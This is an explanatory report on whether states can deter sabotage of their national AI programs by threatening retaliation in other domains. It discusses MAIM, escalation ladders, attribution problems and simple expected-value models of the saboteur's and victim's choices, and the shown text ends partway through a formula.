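# Cross-domain retaliation as a deterrent to sabotage of a national AI program

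## Sabotage of AI programs and the basics of deterrence

Cross-domain retaliation means answering an attack of one kind with a response of another kind, such as answering a cyberattack with trade sanctions or physical sabotage with a military strike. When a state announces such a response in advance to discourage an attack, strategists call it cross-domain deterrence. A state might use it to protect its national AI program, meaning the data centers, chips, models, staff and power supply, public or private, that it needs to develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI. Another state sabotages the program when it deliberately disables or degrades it by covert, cyber or physical means.

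In a hypothetical case, a country's largest AI training site, a data center where many thousands of specialized chips work for months to produce a single model, stops running overnight. Most of the chips and much of the power equipment are beyond repair, but nobody has died. The intelligence services suspect a rival great power that had warned against the project. The country's leaders could rebuild and say nothing, or they could sabotage the rival's own data centers, cut off its trade, strike one of its military bases or threaten something worse. Any reply except silence would also hurt the victim, and none would bring back the lost training run. The benefit of a reply would have to come from its effect on the next attack. Better still for the victim, the prospect of a reply might have deterred this attack.

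States have sabotaged each other's strategic programs before. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They caution that most past sabotage took place in wartime and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the US and China. None of the three targets had a nuclear arsenal like that of the US today, so these precedents are a poor guide to how far fear of retaliation would restrain an attack on a great power's AI program.

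### Punishment, denial and credibility

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that favors an international halt to frontier AI development.) The state that wants to prevent the action draws a red line, a threshold that will trigger a response, and threatens a cost for crossing it. The other state compares that cost with what it hopes to gain.

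Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The usual example is arming an ally so that it can hold off an invasion; for a data center, the equivalents would be air defenses, network security and spare capacity elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to retaliate, so that even a successful attacker ends up worse off. Economic sanctions in response to military aggression are one example, as would be every response available to the leaders in the hypothetical case. MIRI's essay, following the strategist Michael Mazarr, notes that analysts often regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A government that could make its training sites nearly impossible to disable would therefore have less need of threats. Few governments can do that,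 but the others can fall back on punishment.

A threat to punish sabotage works only to the degree that it is credible, meaning that the saboteur believes the victim would carry it out. MIRI splits credibility into capability, which is the technical means to carry out the threat, and will, which is the resolve to use those means despite the consequences for the state that made the threat. A state can have much more of one than the other. For example, no rival doubts that the US could answer the loss of a data center with a nuclear strike, but a rival may well doubt that a US president would have the will to risk American cities over one.

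MIRI's essay adds that the deterring state must be able to detect when someone has crossed the red line, the threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing it, and the prospect of harm must be able to influence the other side's decisions. The second condition is the difficult one for AI, because a saboteur may believe that its survival depends on stopping the program.

### Why a disabled AI program cannot strike back

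Nuclear-armed states face a version of the victim's problem and have largely solved it with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. When two rivals both have this capability, each can destroy the other even after being hit first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point treats the survival of second-strike forces as one of MAD's structural pillars. Missile submarines survive because an attacker cannot find them, and missiles on trucks or trains because they move. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them, and can expect its own missiles to get through.

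The attacker also gains little from destroying most of the nuclear force. Delaney judges in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an attack aided by very advanced AI could leave dozens of warheads ready for launch, and dozens are enough for a catastrophe. The defender's advantage may not last in its present form. The Modern War Institute article considers whether AI could make submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, but predicts that AI will help both hiding and finding, and so speed up the contest between them.

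An AI program has almost none of these protections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They call security at most laboratories lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

In addition to being vulnerable, a training site is poorly suited to retaliation. A missile submarine is built to retaliate, and a single surviving boat can do so alone. A training site produces models that may later have military uses, but it has nothing ready to launch, and if only half of it survives an attack, its owner is left with a slower training run. Other data centers could probably still run older models, which might even help with a cyber response. But the saboteur chooses the time and the targets, so the attack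 could disable the AI systems the victim had planned to use in retaliation.

Analysts disagree about how completely a saboteur could disable a national AI program. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, argues that neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney, responding to similar doubts, says that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to destroy. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. The extent of the damage affects the credibility of retaliation as well as the success of sabotage. A threat of war over a six-month delay is hard to believe unless both governments think those six months will decide which of them dominates the other.

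### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

That fear of domination is the starting point of the best-known proposal on AI sabotage, made in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper, published in March 2025, examines the national security consequences of superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that great powers would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because the rival could either use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance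 with preventive sabotage.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps:

1. espionage against the rival's AI projects;
2. covert sabotage, for instance operations that quietly degrade a training run;
3. overt cyberattacks;
4. kinetic attacks, which cause physical destruction with weapons such as missiles, bombs or drones, on data centers and the infrastructure around them;
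5. threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

A ladder gives the rival a chance to back down at each step. MIRI's essay observes that it also suits a saboteur that has to try the milder methods to learn how well they work. Most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, because it threatens the AI project itself with failure, while threats against other assets are deterrence by punishment. MIRI doubts that denial would be enough. A developer that discovers interference can go back to the last sound copy of its model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. The essay concludes that if sabotage only delays a project that a state believes its security depends on, MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, with much greater risks of escalation.

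Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a rival might continue anyway, but argue that MAIM would still be useful because the rival would have to spend resources protecting its project and might choose less dangerous research methods. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors with almost no human involvement.

### The threat to sabotage and the threat to punish sabotage

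Discussions of MAIM often conflate two threats. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI program if the rival makes a bid for dominance. The threat of retaliation comes from the state with the program, which warns that it will punish anyone who sabotages it. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, as when Barnett and Scher write of states "retaliating" against AI development that violates accepted norms, even though no attack has yet occurred. In this report, retaliation means responding to an attack by punishing the attacker.

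The two threats also have different red lines. Critics of MAIM argue that AI progress is gradual, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A victim of sabotage can draw a clearer line at the upper end of the ladder, since a missile strike on a data center is a distinct event that everyone can see. Covert sabotage is much harder to use as a trigger, because the victim may mistake it for an equipment failure or be unable to establish who was behind it.

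Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM lacks two things that made MAD work: reliable retaliation and clear attribution (establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it). Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM depends on neither, because it is a system of preemption, not of nuclear retaliation like MAD. They compared it to US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. A state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

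This correctly explains what discourages the state building the AI, but it leaves out the saboteur's decision. The saboteur has to consider what will happen to it afterwards. MIRI defines will as resolve despite the negative consequences of acting, and the victim's likely retaliation is among the most serious of these. A state that expects severe punishment for sabotage is less likely to carry it out, so its threat becomes less credible and the project it hoped to discourage goes ahead.

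Delaney includes this effect in his analysis of the argument for MAIM. He treats the US as the leader in AI and China as the possible saboteur. He estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, there would be about a 60% chance of Chinese sabotage delaying US development by at least six months. His first reason for doubt is that China might fear fierce retaliation, particularly if the US had publicly committed to respond. He also notes that China's readiness to attack depends on whether it expects the US to back down. The 60% figure is one analyst's judgment, but his point that China's decision depends on the expected US response does not rely on the exact number. Wildeford and Delaney go further and suggest that the US could refuse to accept MAIM at all by committing in advance to massive retaliation, a strategy they call risky.

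A saboteur could try to avoid punishment by staying anonymous, but an anonymous malfunction communicates very little. Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps on the ladder to communicate rising discomfort and a willingness to go further. The victim must at least suspect who sent that warning to understand it, which makes it hard to maintain that MAIM does not need attribution. A saboteur that lets itself be identified also exposes itself to punishment.

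Retaliation would matter most for kinetic attacks, and saboteurs might be pushed toward these. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest solely on the threat of ballistic attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A saboteur who could use only missiles could hardly expect the victim to miss the attack or treat it as ordinary espionage.

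Hendrycks and Khoja give an example of the kind of threat a victim of sabotage could make. They defend imprecise red lines by noting that US generals have indicated they would be willing to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that the threat works, since rivals may have had no reason to black out the US in peacetime. But if the threat does protect the grid, it does so through the prospect of retaliation in another domain, and a government could try to extend it to the data centers that the grid supplies.

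Mazarr would build on that protective side of deterrence. In his view, MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's secure ability to retaliate rather than on a standing threat to strike first. He proposes that the US make its AI infrastructure and society resilient and preserve an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and want to deter AI-driven conflict partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

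### Replies in kind

The most obvious response to sabotage of an AI program is to sabotage the attacker's AI program in return. This response looks proportionate, is easy to understand, and removes any lead the attacker gained from the attack. The threat of it should be most effective against a close competitor that hopes to disable the leader's program and then overtake it, because that competitor has a valuable program of its own to lose.

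The threat of retaliation in kind weighs much less on a state with little AI. Delaney remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Russia would lose far less from the destruction of its data centers than it would gain by stopping an American superintelligence. Retaliation in kind may therefore do the least harm to the states with the strongest motive for sabotage.

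Retaliation in kind can also fail against a state with a large program. Delaney suggests that a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If so, a victim that disabled Chinese data centers in return would bring about something close to the outcome China wanted. A saboteur that did care about its program could hide, disperse or protect it before attacking. Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets also applies to the victim, which may be unable to inflict comparable damage on a large, scattered program without using nuclear weapons.

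Limited evidence suggests that great powers would tolerate an exchange of sabotage. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, players representing the US and China commonly used covert methods against each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but continued. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game do not bear the losses of a real government. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result in theory. It models the race as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, yet both states choose sabotage. A state that expects to be sabotaged anyway loses nothing further by attacking first, so a threat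 to respond in kind will not deter it. Later versions of the model allow for repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and repetition at least lets a state make its rival's future depend on how the rival behaves now.

If the victim cannot reply in kind, or if such a reply would be too weak, it has to threaten something the saboteur values more than its own AI program, such as its trade, military forces, infrastructure or, at the extreme, its cities. The victim's submarines, aircraft and control over access to markets would survive sabotage of the training site, so in this limited sense a state can keep a second-strike capability for its AI program outside the program itself. A great power's ability to retaliate in these ways is seldom in doubt. The saboteur would be less sure of the victim's will to do so, because each of these replies could expose the victim to losses far greater than that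 of a data center.

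## When a threat of retaliation deters

The saboteur must decide whether to attack before it knows how the victim will respond. If it attacks and the victim establishes who was responsible, the victim then decides whether retaliation is worthwhile. A threat can deter only by influencing the saboteur's forecast of that second decision. A simple model of the two decisions helps distinguish threats the saboteur would believe from threats that would hurt it enough to matter if carried out. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI program, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

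### The saboteur's decision

The saboteur attacks if

s × G > a × r × C

where

- s is the chance that the sabotage succeeds;
- G is the saboteur's gain from success, compared with letting the program continue;
- a is the chance that the victim attributes the attack to the saboteur;
- r is the chance that the victim retaliates once it has done so;
- C is the cost of that retaliation to the saboteur.

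The left side is the expected gain, meaning the gain multiplied by the chance of getting it, and the right side is the expected punishment.

Suppose the sabotage has a 60% chance of success and success is worth 100 to the saboteur, so the expected gain is 60. The victim has a 70% chance of identifying the saboteur, and its retaliation would do 200 in harm on the same scale. If the saboteur thinks there is a 30% chance that the victim would retaliate after identifying it, the expected punishment is 0.7 × 0.3 × 200 = 42, and the saboteur attacks. If it puts that chance at 50%, the expected punishment is 70 and it holds back. The tipping point is about 43%. The victim has the same weapons in both cases, and only the saboteur's estimate of its willingness to retaliate changes.

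Because the right side is a product, a weakness in one factor puts a heavy load on the others. If the victim could attribute only 40% of attacks, the saboteur would have to expect retaliation at least 75% of the time before it held back. (Formal models of uncertain attribution let this chance depend on how both sides behave, whereas here it is a fixed number.)

Better defenses also make a given threat more effective, because the saboteur risks punishment whether or not the sabotage works. If defenses cut the chance of success from 60% to 40%, the expected gain falls to 40, and even the weaker threat in the example, whose expected punishment is 42, is just enough to deter. Wildeford and Delaney likewise argue that either defenses or threats can deter a state that has little confidence in its sabotage.

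A saboteur can also choose its method, which affects the chances of success, identification and retaliation. Delaney lists possible attacks on AI programs, from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and thinks they become much less likely as they become more severe. In the model, one reason is that severe attacks are easier to attribute and more likely to provoke retaliation. A covert operation might succeed only 30% of the time, but if the victim would identify the culprit 40% of the time and then retaliate 30% of the time, the expected gain of 30 exceeds the expected punishment of 24, so the saboteur goes ahead. A missile strike might succeed 90% of the time, but everyone would know who launched it. With an 80% chance of retaliation, the expected punishment of 160 would exceed the expected gain of 90. The threat therefore deters the missile strike but not the covert operation. This still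 helps the victim, since the covert operation usually fails, but the threat's main effect is to change the saboteur's method rather than prevent sabotage.

### The victim's decision

After the attack, the victim retaliates if

V > K + e × L

where V is the benefit of retaliating, K is the direct cost to the victim, e is the chance that the reply leads to a wider war, and L is the victim's loss in such a war. V is chiefly a lower risk of further attacks, since retaliation cannot restore the training run.

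In this example, V is 40 and L is 10,000, a very large loss because the wider war could be nuclear. A cyber reply carries a direct loss of 5 and a 0.2% chance of that war. Its total expected loss is 5 + 20 = 25, less than the benefit of 40, so it is worth making. A conventional strike carries a direct loss of 20 and a 2% chance of war. Its total expected loss is 20 + 200 = 220, more than five times the benefit.

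Almost all of the 220 comes from the risk of war. The strike would be worth making if that risk were below 0.2%, but no government can confidently tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 2%. Two competent advisers could give opposite recommendations from the same intelligence. The victim may therefore not know in advance whether it would strike, and the saboteur is even less able to predict it.

If the saboteur knew all the victim's numbers, it would treat the cyber reply as certain and dismiss the conventional one. But it has to allow for error, so suppose it puts the chance of the cyber reply at 90% and that of the conventional strike at 10%. The cyber reply would cause the saboteur 30 in direct damage, and the conventional strike 200.

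| | Cyber reply | Conventional reply |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's benefit (V) | 40 | 40 |
| Victim's expected cost (K + e × L) | 25 | 220 |
| Worth making? | Yes | No |
| Chance of retaliation, as the saboteur sees it (r) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cost to the saboteur (C) | 30 | 200 |
| Expected punishment (a × r × C, with a = 0.7) | 18.9 | 14 |
| Saboteur's expected gain (s × G) | 60 | 60 |

The expected loss from either threat is far below the saboteur's expected gain of 60, and the two together total only 32.9. The saboteur believes the cyber threat, but the reply is too mild to deter it. Even if attribution and retaliation were certain, the saboteur would lose only 30. At the assumed odds, the cyber reply would have to inflict a loss of more than about 95, over three times as much, to deter sabotage. A cyberattack that severe would probably carry a higher risk of war, which would make the threat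 less believable.

Ellsberg (1968), a strategist at RAND, described this difficulty in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. He wrote that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational. He gave four ways to make them more believable. The threatener can commit itself, either by binding itself irrevocably or by putting up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down. It can also make the other side unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational itself. The last two affect r directly, because a saboteur who calculates that retaliation makes no sense for the victim still cannot rule it out.

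### Why the victim might retaliate anyway

The model assumes that the victim's government controls what happens after the attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling showed how a threat can deter because the government lacks that control. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" (Schelling, 1980). A government can hardly convince a rival that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited loss. It can much more easily convince the rival that the loss would set off a crisis, with forces on alert and ships and aircraft close together, in which an accident, a false warning or a local commander's mistake might start the war.

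The risk of an unintended war can make an otherwise weak threat strong enough to deter. Suppose that an attack on the AI program would set off a crisis with a 0.5% chance of a war that neither side chose, and that the saboteur would also lose 10,000 in this war. This risk adds 50 to the saboteur's expected loss, raising it from the 18.9 caused by the cyber reply to 68.9, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

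But the victim bears the same risk, and an extra expected loss of 50 is more than the whole benefit it gets from retaliating. If it decided calmly after the attack, the most risk it would accept along with a cyber reply is 0.35%. Even if the saboteur were certain to face that much risk, its expected loss would total 53.9, just short of what would deter it. In this example, the risk deters the saboteur only if it is larger than the victim would choose to create, so some of it has to come from the crisis itself. Whether sabotage of a data center would produce such a crisis depends heavily on the method. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is bound up with economic and military power, so an attack may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. That is plausible for a missile strike, but a training run that fails for reasons nobody can identify would not put any forces on alert.

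Reputation is a more deliberate reason to retaliate. Other states watch how the victim responds, and letting one attack pass may invite more, on its AI program or on something else. V should include this effect. But reputation would justify the conventional strike in the example only if it raised V from 40 to more than 220, so the victim would have to think that one unanswered attack would do lasting damage to its position.

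Research on promises gives some reason for caution about relying on reputation to make a threat credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One tool is audience costs, the damage a government suffers at home and abroad when it breaks its word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the US seemed to benefit. Voters may be more willing to punish a leader who fails to carry out a threat to retaliate, because they have just seen their own country attacked. Abroad, though, states hold each other to account through repeated dealings, so a reputation is worth less if both sides think the race for advanced AI will permanently settle the balance of power.

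Repetition does not necessarily calm the rivalry. In RAND's model of the race, adding repeated rounds worsened competitive incentives and instability, as did adding "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes.

Anger could lead a government to retaliate even when neither security nor reputation would justify it. Delaney warns that if China used sabotage to press the US into slowing down, hawks might prevail in Washington even if negotiation were in the American interest, because submitting would look weak. Wildeford and Delaney add that opponents could portray any settlement as giving in to blackmail, though they note that anti-war sentiment might push the other way. A government deciding how to answer an attack that had already happened would face the same pressures, and they would be much stronger if the attack had killed people. One could count the satisfaction of revenge as part of V, but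 it may be more accurate to say that an angry government would not do this calculation at all, so a saboteur that relied on it could badly misjudge the response. Ellsberg concluded that payoffs are subjective, so logic alone cannot settle whether a threat will work.

The most straightforward reason to retaliate is to prevent a second attack. If the victim plans to rebuild, it will soon have another program to lose, and some forms of retaliation would destroy the means of attacking it. Suppose that the rebuilt program is worth 400 to the victim, and that a strike on the saboteur's missile bases would cut the chance of a second successful attack from 70% to 10%. That reduction alone is worth 0.6 × 400 = 240, enough to justify the conventional strike despite its expected cost of 220. The saboteur can see that the victim now stands to gain by carrying out its threat, because doing so would protect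 the rebuilt program.

The same reasoning could make the first attack bigger. A saboteur that expects a strike on its missile bases has a reason to use the missiles while it can, or to hit the victim's forces as well as its data centers. In the example, the strike is barely worthwhile, and it would not be if the risk of war were 3% instead of 2%. A saboteur with more than one way to reach the program might also be just as able to attack again after the strike. The argument for the strike is strongest where the saboteur depends on a few weapons or bases that the victim can find.

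### A saboteur that expects subjugation

The discussion so far has assumed that the saboteur has a moderate amount to gain. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for MAIM, however, concerns a rival's bid for dominance, and a state that believes it faces one has far more at stake. It may fear that the rival's AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest describe as the ability to prevail in every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. At the extreme, it may expect the rival to end its existence as an independent state. Patell and Guest write that a government in that position could consider the risk of escalation to nuclear war worth taking.

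In the model, this fear makes G very large. If G is 1,000 instead of 100, and the other terms stay the same with r at 50%, the expected gain from sabotage is 600. To deter it, C must exceed 600 / (0.7 × 0.5), or about 1,714, which is more than eight times C in the first example. Even if retaliation were certain, C would still have to exceed about 857.

It is hard to inflict that much harm without threatening the wider war. A conventional strike that did 200 in direct damage would bring the saboteur's expected harm to 1,714 only if it also carried about a 15% chance of a war that did the saboteur 10,000 in damage. The victim would have to accept the same chance of war, and would do so only if it valued retaliation at more than about 1,530. The victim may well have more at stake too, since a program that could make it dominant is worth more to protect. But if its benefit from retaliating rose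 tenfold along with the saboteur's gain, from 40 to 400, it would accept only a 3.8% chance of war. Under these assumptions, a desperate saboteur might still face retaliation, but it has little reason to expect a response severe enough to deter it.

The fear behind this argument has some historical support. Mazarr observes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. Delaney notes that the US has at times pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests, and that most states put their sovereignty above everything else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the state with the advanced AI will not or cannot credibly promise to refrain from using it for domination.

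Sabotage usually only delays the victim's program, which weakens the argument. The victim can rebuild, concentrate its surviving chips on its most important project and guard that project better. The saboteur's gain is the value of the delay, which may be much smaller than the value of never being subjugated. Suppose subjugation would be a loss of 1,000 for the saboteur, and a successful attack lowers the chance of this from 80% to 60%. G is then 200, and with r still at 50%, retaliation needs to inflict a loss of only about 343 to deter. An attack could even raise the chance of subjugation later by convincing the victim that the saboteur is an enemy it must defeat. The delay would be worth much more if the saboteur could use it to catch up or to negotiate limits on both programs.

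War may threaten the saboteur's survival as well. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the model, if war were the only downside of attacking, the saboteur would accept a chance of war up to s × G / L, which is 6% with G at 1,000 and L at 10,000. A government that considered subjugation just as bad as nuclear war, and expected sabotage to remove the danger entirely, would accept up to 60%. The desperation argument therefore depends largely on how leaders rank two disasters that none of them has experienced. The immediacy of war counts against attacking, since domination might never happen. But leaders who think their own rule would end in either case may still prefer to fight.

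The saboteur is also unlikely to be certain that subjugation is coming. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the US is on course to get one, or that the US would use it to destroy another state's independence. If the saboteur thought each of these had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of subjugation would be one in eight. A loss of 1,000 would then count as 125, and retaliation that inflicted a loss of about 214 would be enough to deter, close to the figure in the first example. Patell and Guest add that the saboteur may expect any American advantage to be temporary. Delaney suggests that even a US sure of defeating China might find the confrontation too expensive, because it would lose trade and divert resources from rapid growth at home.

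These doubts give the victim another way to deter, which is to reassure the saboteur. Retaliation works on the right side of the saboteur's formula, while reassurance lowers G on the left. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to reassurance. The first is that a promise made now has to hold after AI has made the US much more powerful, when a penalty that seems large today might look trivial. The second is that intentions change, since a new president, or the same one once dominance is within reach, may want different things. Delaney mentions the option of writing into the specifications for American AI models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that the US would bind itself so firmly.

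A rival may not need complete reassurance, only enough confidence that war looks worse than waiting. Threats can undermine that confidence. A threat of devastating retaliation might confirm the rival's belief that the US intends to dominate it, so that it expects to gain more from sabotage as well as lose more.

### How likely sabotage is

Experts disagree widely about the danger of preventive war over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would make such a war more or less likely in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the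 Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that preventive attacks are relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

That second finding conflicts with the usual view that the state that is behind attacks the leader out of desperation. If the leader is the more likely attacker, the victim would be deciding whether to retaliate against a state with stronger AI, which might expect that AI to weaken the retaliation. The saboteur's C would then be lower than one would expect from the victim's arsenal.

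Delaney gives the most explicit estimate for the usual case, with China as the saboteur. He divides the argument for MAIM into three premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. China expects that American superintelligence, with no equal elsewhere, would leave it nearly powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would lose control of the country or China would cease to be a great power (about 70%).
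2. China responds with sabotage that delays US AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The US backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months and perhaps much longer. That description does not quite fit his definitions, because the second premise already requires a six-month delay. The first two premises together have a probability of 42%, which is a better estimate of the chance that China, fearing American dominance, carries out damaging sabotage. The 25% is the chance that this happens and the US then gives way.

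Fear of retaliation is a reason to doubt the second premise in Delaney's estimate, and it also underlies the third, which concerns whether the US would accept the risk of war. China's choice therefore depends on the US's choice, yet Delaney treats the premises as largely independent when he multiplies their probabilities.

Because of this connection, a threat to retaliate can make sabotage less likely without making war less likely. Suppose that a firm American threat reduced the chance of Chinese sabotage from 60% to 40%, and also reduced the chance of the US backing down after an attack from 60% to 40%. The overall chance of damaging sabotage would fall from 42% to 28%. But the chance that China attacks and the US refuses to back down would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 16.8% without the threat and 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 16.8% with it. Some of those cases would stop short of war, since the US might harden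 its data centers and carry on. The two countries would fight in the rest, and in this example the threat would make those cases no less likely.

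## Detection, attribution and the legal right to respond

The saboteur's calculation above used a single number for the chance that the victim attributes an attack. To attribute an attack, a government has to notice the damage, rule out an accident and identify the perpetrator. It will then usually want to persuade its allies and its own public. It also has to classify the act, because international law allows a much stronger response to an armed attack than to a lesser wrong. A saboteur escapes punishment if the victim fails at any of the first three steps, and may escape if the victim fails at either of the last two.

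### From a failed training run to a decision

Companies often spend months training a model and get a worse result than they hoped, even without sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even when the software has no faults, which makes many cyberattacks hard to distinguish from ordinary failures, and that some of these attacks leave few signs of intrusion. Engineers who blame their own design choices will not call the intelligence services. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that Iran attributed the damage from Stuxnet to faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic saboteurs.

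If the engineers become suspicious, they still have to show that somebody interfered, since a software bug, a batch of bad chips or a careless employee can do similar damage. Identifying the culprit is even harder, because attackers can work through computers in other countries and copy other groups' tools. Suppose the victim of a covert operation notices that something is wrong 80% of the time, rules out an accident in 70% of those cases, and identifies the culprit in 70% of the cases that remain. Its chance of attributing the operation is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%, close to the 40% in the earlier example. Identifying the culprit every time in the last step would raise this only to 56%. A government that spends heavily on tracing hackers will still miss many attacks if the companies that run its data centers do not notice them.

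After a missile strike, the victim can usually complete the same three steps within hours. A state can deny its use of open force for a while. Baliga and colleagues mention the soldiers without insignia who entered Ukraine in March 2014 while Russia denied any involvement. But a victim would not mistake a wrecked building for a disappointing training run, and few states own missiles that could have wrecked it. As in the earlier example, the threat of retaliation therefore deters overt sabotage better than covert sabotage, even if the victim is equally determined to answer both.

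The need to stay hidden limits the damage a saboteur can do. A company may put one weak model down to bad luck, but five in a row would make it suspicious. A saboteur that fears retaliation therefore has to keep its interference mild or infrequent, which helps the victim somewhat even if it never learns of the interference.

The fourth step, persuasion, can fail even after the first three have succeeded. An intelligence agency may be sure of the culprit because of a source inside the rival's government, but unwilling to expose that source to persuade a skeptical ally. Doubt may also persist inside the victim's own government. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and the plans of a Mars orbiter from US networks, in an operation that investigators called Titan Rain. The trail led to internet addresses in China, but somebody else could have been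 using them. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of American retaliation to this uncertainty.

### Observing progress and observing sabotage

Critics of MAIM have raised a different problem of detection, which is easy to confuse with the victim's. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires the US and China to see how close the other is to superintelligence, and gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

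- Chips, computing power and data centers are visible but may be a poor guide to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less hardware than its US competitors.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence services to recognize it and act.
- Development is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites.
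- The spying that a state needs in order to monitor a rival can also serve to steal the rival's secrets, so it may itself raise tensions.

A state could therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a real bid for dominance. In the essay's example, the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, but China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

These difficulties fall mainly on the would-be saboteur, which has to judge a secret program from outside and predict where it is going. The victim is investigating a past event on its own territory, where it can examine the machines and question the staff. Secrecy hides a project's progress from a rival, but it doesn't help the project's owner identify who sabotaged it.

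A victim that finds an intruder in a laboratory's network may be unable to tell whether the intruder was monitoring progress or preparing sabotage, so the surveillance that MAIM depends on could itself cause false alarms. A state that mistakes a harmless project for a bid for dominance and sabotages it also gives the victim more reason to retaliate. The victim knows that it made no such bid and will probably see the attack as plain aggression.

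### Deterrence when the evidence is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues built a formal model of a state that cannot be sure who attacked it. One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack and chooses whether to do so. The defender then receives a signal representing all its evidence, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

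The defender can fail to detect an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where none occurred. The last of these happened before the 2018 US midterm elections, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database. In fact, the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate an attack.

In the model, the defender retaliates against a suspect if

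y > (1 − β) × z

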